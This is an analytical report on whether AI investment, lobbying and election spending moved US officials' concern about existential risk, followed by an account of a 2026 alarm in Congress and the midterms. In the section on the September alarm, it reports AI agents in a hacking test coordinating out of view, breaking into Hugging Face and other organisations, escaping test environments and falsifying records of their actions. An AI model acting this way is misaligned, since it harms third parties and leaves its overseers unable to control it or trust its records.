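Another workaround is to bet on events that would come before extinction and leave people alive to collect, such as an AI system passing a test or causing a million deaths. These markets can work, but traders would still have to judge for themselves how likely extinction is after the earlier event. The most relevant questions also attract fewer forecasters. In June 2026 the Metaculus question Andrews and Farboodi used had more than 1,900, while one about the time between a weak form of general AI and superintelligence had 344.

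Metaculus users earn points instead of betting money, but the problem remains, because a forecaster who says extinction is unlikely will score well in every future where anyone is left to keep score. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and it could check those predictions straight away. This method rewards participants for knowing what the group believes, even if the group is wrong. In that tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent for the median AI specialist.

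## Whether investment made policymakers take the risk seriously

Official interest in existential risk has not risen and fallen with investment in AI. It surged in 2023, when spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets fell slightly, and faded in early 2025, when that spending was rising fast. The four companies expect to spend about $750 billion on these assets in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2022. Investment has made AI matter far more to governments, which gives them a reason to pay attention to its dangers even if few investors fear extinction. But the money at stake also gives them a reason not to slow AI down.

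### Four ways money could change minds

| Route | How it could work | Effect on concern about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spending as a signal | An official sees the sums and concludes that insiders expect very powerful AI | Raises it, if she also thinks powerful AI is dangerous |
| Economic dependence | Growth and share prices come to rely on AI, so slowing it could cause a recession | Lowers it, or lowers the willingness to act on it |
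| Lobbying and elections | Companies and their owners pay for lobbyists and campaign advertisements | Either way, depending on who pays |
| Record valuations | People listen to the head of a trillion-dollar company, including when he gives warnings | Raises interest in AI, though perhaps in jobs or inequality |

Investment can affect the same policymaker in more than one way. A senator might conclude from the spending that superintelligence is coming, then vote against restrictions because builders in her state depend on new data centres.

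### What the spending is evidence of

Capital expenditure is a costly signal of expected profit. A company that puts $150 billion into data centres in a single year presumably expects customers to pay for what they produce, so it probably believes its own forecasts of very capable AI. To conclude from this spending that the product is dangerous, an official needs another premise, such as that people would probably lose control of a system that capable.

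Suppose a senator sees a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within a decade. She thinks companies would be 90 per cent likely to spend this much if it were coming, because insiders would see the signs, and 60 per cent likely if AI were merely going to be a good business. Having seen the spending, she should raise her estimate to:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Suppose AI companies' spending raises a policymaker's estimate of the chance that superintelligence will be built from 20 to 27 per cent. If she thinks superintelligence would have a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, her estimate of the existential risk rises from 2 to 2.7 per cent. If she agrees with Marc Andreessen that AI poses no existential risk, her estimate stays at zero however much the companies spend.

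Her estimate moves so little because the companies have ordinary reasons to spend. Microsoft's cloud computing sales grew by 48 per cent in the year to September 2026, and Google's more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth in core* (2026). Google also has to defend its search engine against chatbots. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a blogger's annual review of the spending, calls that threat "existential" for the search business. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told analysts he had no "very precise plan" for each AI product. A chief executive who fears falling behind rivals could spend just as much as one who expects superintelligence.

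Senator Bernie Sanders came close to citing investment as a reason to take AI risk seriously when he opened a panel on the subject at the end of April 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting, he called AI "the most profound technological revolution in world history" and cited both large corporate investments and experts' warnings. The investments supported his claim about the scale of the change, but he relied on the experts to show that it was dangerous. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, gave a reason for the danger when he told the panel that researchers have no reliable way to align autonomous AI agents with human goals.

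When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, won re-election in November, he said that tech titans "build bunkers" while warning that their AI risks human extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A bunker is better evidence of fear than a data centre, because its owner does not expect to profit from it. But a billionaire can easily afford a bunker, and may have built it in case of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

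The Trump administration treats the same investment as a source of growth. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, predicts "significant boosts to productivity and growth" from AI. In a post on 14 September, Trump called claims that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He also wrote that AI and data centres would be the strongest economic engine in history, ahead of oil, gold and the internet, according to 财联社's *AI减速论”愈演愈烈 特朗普再度驳斥* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, described him as rejecting voters' turn against the technology.

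Other politicians see the spending as a mistake. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that progressive members of the House introduced a resolution on 29 October against bailing out AI companies if the bubble bursts. Sanders, Trump and the House progressives had roughly the same figures, so their conclusions must depend mostly on what they already believed.

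### An economy that relies on AI

Officials have become more reluctant to slow AI as the economy relies more on it. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2026, two months after leaving that post, he said that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026) reported his claim that AI had produced 75 per cent of first-quarter economic growth.

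Estimates of this dependence vary widely. The highest figure is based on Fortune (2026), which reported that investment in computers, software and research added 1.52 percentage points to growth in that quarter, out of a total of 2 per cent. But businesses buy plenty of computers and software that have little to do with AI. The bank ING attributed about a third of growth in 2026 to technology investment led by AI, according to Forbes' *Pravi razlog zbog kojeg Trump snažno gura razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026). Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that data centres and chip factories had added an average of only 0.4 percentage points a year to growth since 2022. Even that may be too high, because America imports some of the equipment.

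A collapse would still damage the economy. Forbes described a scenario from the credit rating agency Fitch in which American share prices fall by about 35 per cent in six months and the economy shrinks by about 1.5 per cent the following year. Fitch does not expect this to happen. Someone who saw even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and thought a slowdown would remove most of it, should willingly accept a recession of that size in exchange. But a president whose party faces voters within two months has a strong incentive not to.

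Dependence on AI investment can also change what officials say. In September, Trump privately worried that public hysteria about AI could jolt a stock market concentrated in AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026). If so, his public dismissal of the danger is weaker evidence of what he believes, because he would have wanted to calm investors whether or not he thought AI was dangerous.

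Investment isn't the only reason for this reluctance. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium that month because he thought America would "lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He could have made that argument even if AI had contributed nothing to growth.

### Attention drawn by record valuations

Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the $30 billion figure alongside the decision to hold back Mythos and the growing use of AI to write AI companies' own code, and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. A busy official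 who would never read a paper on alignment might well come across the warnings in an article about the fastest-growing company in American history.

It's hard to find an official who says that investment made policymakers take existential risk seriously. Great wealth also raises concerns about who benefits from AI and who holds power over it. Representative Greg Casar, who worked with Sanders on the bill to ban superintelligence, promised after the midterms to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Most of that promise reflects those concerns. The word "lives" might include extinction, but it might equally mean people harmed by chatbots.

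### Spending and attention year by year

If spending had been the main cause of official concern, the two should have risen and fallen together.

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change from previous year | Official attention to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | Very little |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | Sharp rise, with Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit |
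| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | Steady, with mentions of control in EU law and a Chinese framework |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | Fall early in the year, then a partial recovery |
| 2026 | About $750 billion (planned) | +80% | Sharp rise, with US–China talks and a Security Council meeting |

The figures up to 2025 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Vanguard does not name the companies, but its totals for 2023 to 2025 are within about 4 per cent of the totals for these four in The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) and Platformonomics. Voronoi puts the 2022 total for the four plus Oracle at $162 billion. Subtracting the $6.7 billion that Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives for Oracle leaves about $155 billion.

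Companies also define capex differently. Microsoft includes equipment it acquires through long leases, while Alphabet counts only cash payments. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. None of the companies publishes the exact share that goes to AI, according to Epoch AI, a research institute.

The companies raised their combined spending plans for 2026 several times, from more than $630 billion in February (Fortune, 2026) to as much as $725 billion in April and about $750 billion in October. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than greater ambition. Meta partly blamed component costs when it raised its budget in April. Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

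Spending did not match policymakers' attention to the risk in two of the most important periods. Meta and Amazon's cloud business cut capex in 2023, the year in which Sunak warned about losing control of AI. On 7 February 2025, The Irish Times reported that the four companies planned to spend more than $320 billion that year, and within days Vance was playing down safety in Paris. Epoch AI found that capex at the four companies and Oracle grew at a fairly steady 72 per cent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, which cannot by itself explain why attention fell and then recovered.

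A delay between spending and attention might explain the mismatch. Data centres take a long time to build, and Google needed more than a year after the release of ChatGPT to speed up its construction noticeably. If officials reacted a year late, though, the 56 per cent jump in spending in 2024 should have raised concern in early 2025. A two-year delay fits much better. The 35 per cent rise in 2021 would match the surge of attention in 2023, the fall in 2023 would match the retreat of 2025, and the jump in 2024 would match the alarm of 2026. But with so few years to compare, it is easy to find some delay that fits. A two-year delay would also imply that Sunak was responding to investment from 2021, which was not all for AI and included many Amazon warehouses.

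Investment and policymakers' concern more plausibly have a common cause. ChatGPT startled politicians and technology companies at the end of 2022. Politicians could respond with a speech within months, but the companies took longer because they had to redesign and build data centres. Improvements in AI models have since been a reason for both investment and official concern.

Investment probably had its largest effect by paying for the models that later alarmed governments. Developers needed enormous computing power to train and run a model like Mythos, which helped to bring about the US–China talks. But officials were reacting to what the model could do. If the same money had produced only better shopping assistants, it probably would not have led to a Security Council meeting about safety. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, technology investment rose about twice as much relative to the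 American economy during the dot-com boom of the 1990s as it has during the current AI boom. That earlier boom did not make governments fear that the internet would cause human extinction.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies spend far more on lobbying than they used to, though the sums are tiny compared with their other costs. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

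The number of organisations lobbying on AI almost doubled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, to more than 500, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Nearly all of that growth had happened by mid-2024, so lobbying could have contributed to the retreat on existential risk in early 2025. But many of these organisations were concerned with other issues, such as copyright protection for the recording industry and age discrimination in hiring for AARP, which represents older Americans.

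Companies also lobby for reasons other than preventing regulation. In 2026 OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and legal protection for competitors that share information. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies lobbied as much to win government support as to deter rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

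Much more money went into elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American federal campaigns. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports a single, light set of national rules instead of separate state laws. Public First supports stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Anthropic eventually provided half of the $80 million raised by the group's Public First Action arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta separately committed $65 million to state elections.

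| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; Andreessen's venture capital firm | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning congressional candidates | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. Infobae reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Not all of these two groups' money was on that side.

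Their best-known fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) explained that he sponsored a state bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost his primary in June. The victory also set Leading the Future back, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million.

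The success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In a harder contest, its Republican arm and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a senator from South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on catastrophic AI risk. He already took the risk seriously, so his victory changes who sits in Congress but does not show that money changed anyone's mind.

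Voters often could not tell that the elections had anything to do with AI. One industry-funded advertisement praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to big drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Both networks also mostly avoided contested general-election races, which received 5 per cent of their direct spending, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported by HR NEWS.

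Politicians do not always side with the groups that spend money to support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, and he then supported state regulation of AI. Even the candidates Public First backs tend to talk about smaller dangers than extinction. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised rules for chatbots and more transparency, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

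Members of Congress may be less afraid of pro-industry money after Democrats won the midterms with the help of voters' anger at the industry. That money can still block legislation, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings about recursive self-improvement in June 2026, shortly after announcing that they had filed for stock market listings. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that critics attributed several motives to them. Sacks has said that Anthropic engages in "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would sideline competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, thought the talk of slowing down was "pre-IPO marketing" to soothe a hostile public. In September, Sacks added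 that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

The timing of the warnings deserves some suspicion, but they began before the share sales. OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international body that could limit the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was losing its focus on safety. Altman also said in September that he would delay OpenAI's listing until at least 2027 over safety concerns, which would be strange if the warnings were meant to sell shares quickly.

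Companies also do not need to warn of extinction to pay for AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have financed the industry's largest spending programme while describing much milder dangers in their annual reports.

Defenders of the companies reply that warnings also invite regulation. In 2026 the US government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. A company that only wanted to excite investors would have good reason to avoid such scrutiny.

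That is a good answer to the charge of hype, but a poor one to Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hold back its competitors. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot, but the details of the rules matter more than this advantage. Anthropic supports California's law, which covers only frontier models, so it restricts Anthropic and does little to burden a small competitor. The law could still suit Anthropic if the company already did most of what it requires.

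The suspicion has consequences even if it is mistaken. When Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead", but to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He acknowledged that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. Officials like him have to rely on insiders to judge how dangerous unreleased models are, and many of those insiders own shares whose value depends on public opinion of the company.

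## The alarm of 2026: incidents, insider warnings and an election

Talk of existential risk probably spread further through the US Congress in one week of September 2026 than in the previous three years. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Within three days dozens of lawmakers had called for action, and a few days later 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The recess went ahead, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Coxon's warning seems to have spread so widely because AI agents had recently broken out of a test and senior colleagues said he was right. November's elections then went badly for the AI industry, but voters appear to have cared more about data centres and the cost of living than about extinction.

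### From the intrusion to the chief executives

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies publish a letter about slowing automated AI development |
| 26 August | Independent reviewers publish their findings on the intrusion |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Lawmakers from both parties call for action |
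| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and other company heads agree |
| 14 September | Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax |
| 16 September | 107 House Democrats ask the Speaker to keep the House in session |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

The intrusion happened during a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents. Each should have worked alone, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reviewed the incident independently. They found agents exploring ways to hide or falsify records of their actions, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked contained faked records,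 though the fakery was small in scale. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its own model was responsible.

The agents' behaviour fits part of the argument for existential risk, since they did something their developer had not intended and some tried to cover it up. But METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored, and OpenAI contained them once it found out. The incident is much better evidence that developers can lose track of their models than that developers would be unable to regain control.

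The employees' letter came two weeks later. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and that they asked for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Asking for such tools is a smaller request than asking for a pause.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving while the company was preparing to go public, which is evidence that he was sincere, though he may not have earned many shares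 in so short a time.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was worried about future superintelligent systems capable of recursive self-improvement. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, in International Business Times, includes that caveat, but many other accounts left it out. Some also confused the two time frames. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

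Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, added that concern rises with seniority inside the companies, though nobody has published figures to confirm this. He said worried people keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

None of these estimates was new to people in the field. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey, AI researchers' typical answer was already 10 per cent when they were asked specifically about losing control.

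On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety measures and independent evaluations could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The heads of four rival companies were now publicly saying that the industry should slow down, which is step 4 on the scale of recognition, in words. But their companies were still competing to build more capable models. On 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

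### The reaction in Congress

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. In the count made at the start of the year, only 14 members had seemed at least somewhat concerned about the safety of very advanced AI.

Rozen, reporting for Reuters, named three Democratic senators among the new voices who had seldom taken a strong part in debates about AI. Patty Murray of Washington is the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal money, and Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona are possible presidential candidates in 2028. "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously," Kelly wrote. Others had long been worried and saw an opportunity. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number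 739" for his bill to require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

Ted Cruz may be the most interesting convert. In the spring he had spoken vaguely of "downside risks", but on 9 September he told a daytime television programme that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". It reminded him of interviewing Musk the year before, when Musk put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Cruz had therefore already heard much the same number from someone more famous, without sounding this alarmed in public. Despite his concern, he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his exit with non-profits that warn about extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said that the decision was his own.

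Two letters to the leaders of the House show how differently members understood the problem. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted one asking the House to return immediately and stay in session until Congress advanced bipartisan safeguards. The draft, quoted in *Scoop* (Solender, 2026), referred to "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence". In it, Liccardo also imagined children who had read "a post-apocalyptic history" called *Why Congress Slept*. The draft had four signatures on 11 September. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had 107 five days later. The signatories made up about a quarter of the House and roughly half of its Democrats, but included no Republicans.

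The number is striking, though members risked little by signing. Those in close races wanted to be at home campaigning, and they could ask for the recess to be cancelled, almost certain that Speaker Mike Johnson would refuse. He signalled the same day that it would go ahead, and it began a day early because he cancelled the votes planned for the Thursday.

Ten members, three of them Republicans, sent the other letter. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and asked for legislation "before true catastrophes occur". They relied on the independent review of the Hugging Face intrusion, and on disclosures from Anthropic and Meta about agents that had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. They particularly wanted to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Republicans seem to have been more willing to sign a letter about hacking than one with a joke about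 the apocalypse, although that letter's demand to cancel the recess may also have put them off.

Members of Congress also opened inquiries. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that his Senate subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the intrusion. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Bernie Sanders invited senators to his own private briefing. All of these efforts could turn up facts about loss of control, but only Sanders had made human extinction a main theme.

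But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because its members could learn about the subject "for me".

### The president, the Speaker and the Pentagon

Over about two days, Trump made several statements about AI that were not very consistent. At his golf course in Ireland, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but that "negative voices" were raising matters they shouldn't, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On Sunday night he said he was not "downplaying" the risks and that AI would be "more good than bad". On Monday 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called the idea of AI taking over and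 destroying the world a hoax.

Trump rejected new rules, arguing that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. He evidently thought the executives' calls for regulation made them look foolish or insincere. Those calls could as easily be a reason to believe them, because people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them unless they fear something worse. The executives may, however, have expected gentler rules than the ones he described.

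Johnson's argument was more careful. He told CNN on 13 September that an emergency session would make America lose the race with China, which he called a threat to every American. He said that lawmakers should not panic, that AI companies also bore responsibility, and that Congress should meet their chief executives. He did not say that the danger was imaginary, and his argument does not depend on its being so.

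Whether the argument works depends on what America would be racing towards. Falling behind is dangerous if the main threat is an adversary using powerful AI first, but the country that builds superintelligence first gains nothing if nobody can control it. Even then, a slowdown in America alone might not help, because Chinese companies could carry on. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion and called for urgent talks with Beijing on safety and testing. Trump and Xi announced a dialogue about two weeks later.

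At the Pentagon, the dismissal came mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to The Korea Daily's summary, he told a defence conference that the warnings were well-crafted tweets expressing a fear of data centres and of change. He thought market competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. Competition is an odd remedy, since Coxon and Marks both blamed it for making companies reckless. Michael also had reason to be unfriendly, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and he was moving the department's classified work to other companies. This doesn't make him wrong about extinction, but his comments are poor evidence of what the wider defence establishment thinks. The survey of 111 national security professionals published eight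 days earlier suggests more concern than he showed.

### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before 2026. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also just left OpenAI, put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. He had refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

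A communications adviser told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before Coxon. That may be true, but those who specialise in the subject had. A Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley took testimony from William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, in September 2024.

It helps to compare Coxon's resignation with those departures and with the employees' letter.

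| | OpenAI departures, May–June 2024 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Coxon's resignation, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent escape from a test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current staff who agreed | A few, mostly anonymous | More than 1,300 | Senior staff, by name |
| Time to a national election | 5–6 months | 14 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Reach on social media | Much smaller | No sign of similar reach | More than 110 million views |

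The incidents are the strongest of the four explanations for the difference from 2024. In 2024 a sceptical lawmaker could say that an AI system escaping its developer was science fiction. By September 2026 it had happened, and Marks cited the hacks in support of Coxon. The timing also fits, because some members of Congress were acting before Coxon's post. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced their shutdown bill on 23 July, House Democrats asked Johnson in August to call company heads to testify, and Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. But the intrusion had been public for almost two months without causing anything like the reaction of 9 September, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

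Agreement from inside the companies made the warning harder to dismiss. A company can more easily describe a former employee as disgruntled or badly informed than the person who currently runs its alignment research. Axios judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". In 2024, the OpenAI employees who joined a public letter about such risks while still at the company did so anonymously. But insider support does not explain why the July letter, which more than a thousand insiders had joined, did not have the same effect. Perhaps its request for tools to slow automated development sounded technical, while "AI could kill all humans" was easy to understand. The chief executives' agreement cannot have started the reaction in Congress, because it came three days after the first wave of statements, but it may have helped Liccardo's letter gain signatures.

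The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to attack a Republican Speaker who was sending the House home. Joe Morelle of New York said that Republicans "should be ashamed", and many of his colleagues talked about dealing with AI after they had won. Barack Obama told Democrats at a fundraiser to find a clear message on AI. But Murray, Murphy, Kelly, Cruz, Hawley and Blumenthal, all prominent in the response, did not face voters in 2026, though they could still have been thinking of their parties or of 2028. The OpenAI departures also took place in an election year and did not become a campaign issue, so an election alone is not enough to turn such events into one.

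Social media carried the warning to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Coxon's thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours and more than 110 million by the end of the week. Views count how often the post appeared on a screen, so the number of readers is much smaller. Cruz said he had read it. The other explanations account for part of the thread's reach, since people shared it because Hubinger had endorsed it and because they had heard about the hacking. Leike had announced his reasons on the same platform, but they reached far fewer people.

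A single case is not enough to separate these explanations. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and the table above contains only three. The conditions also affected one another, and nobody can observe what would have happened in September without the Hugging Face intrusion. The order of events can still rule out some causes, and some lawmakers indicated what influenced them. Cruz said what he had read, and ten House members cited the review of the intrusion. On this evidence, the incidents and the thread both mattered, but how much each contributed is guesswork. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, also says those two events did more than any others to build support in Congress.

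### What the midterms showed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

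Polls gave very different impressions of how much AI had mattered.

| Poll | Answer | Share of voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress | 23% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| NBC exit poll | Data centres were a "major" factor | 33% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| NBC poll before the election | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
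| Cygnal poll after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, gives the exit poll's total of 56 per cent. That total is compatible with the small figures below it because a voter can call several issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. Someone who cared most about prices and also disliked a nearby data centre would appear in the 56 per cent but not in the 3 per cent. The exit poll did not measure fear of superintelligence. Lau and colleagues describe it as being about "AI and data centers", while other accounts mention only data centres.

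Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that data centres were the decisive issue in the midterms. It said voters objected to them mainly because of electricity prices, so anger about data centres added to anger about the cost of living. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to gain from the subject. CBS News (2026) attributed the result mainly to the economy and to voters' rejection of Trump's policies, including tariffs and the war with Iran.

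The best evidence on why people disliked data centres is an August survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Respondents gave their reasons in their own words, and damage to the environment came first, at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15 per cent, distrust of AI and its industry at 13 per cent, and utility bills at 10 per cent. These answers do not support Reason's claim that electricity prices were the main objection, though some people who mentioned the environment or their quality of life may have had energy in mind too.

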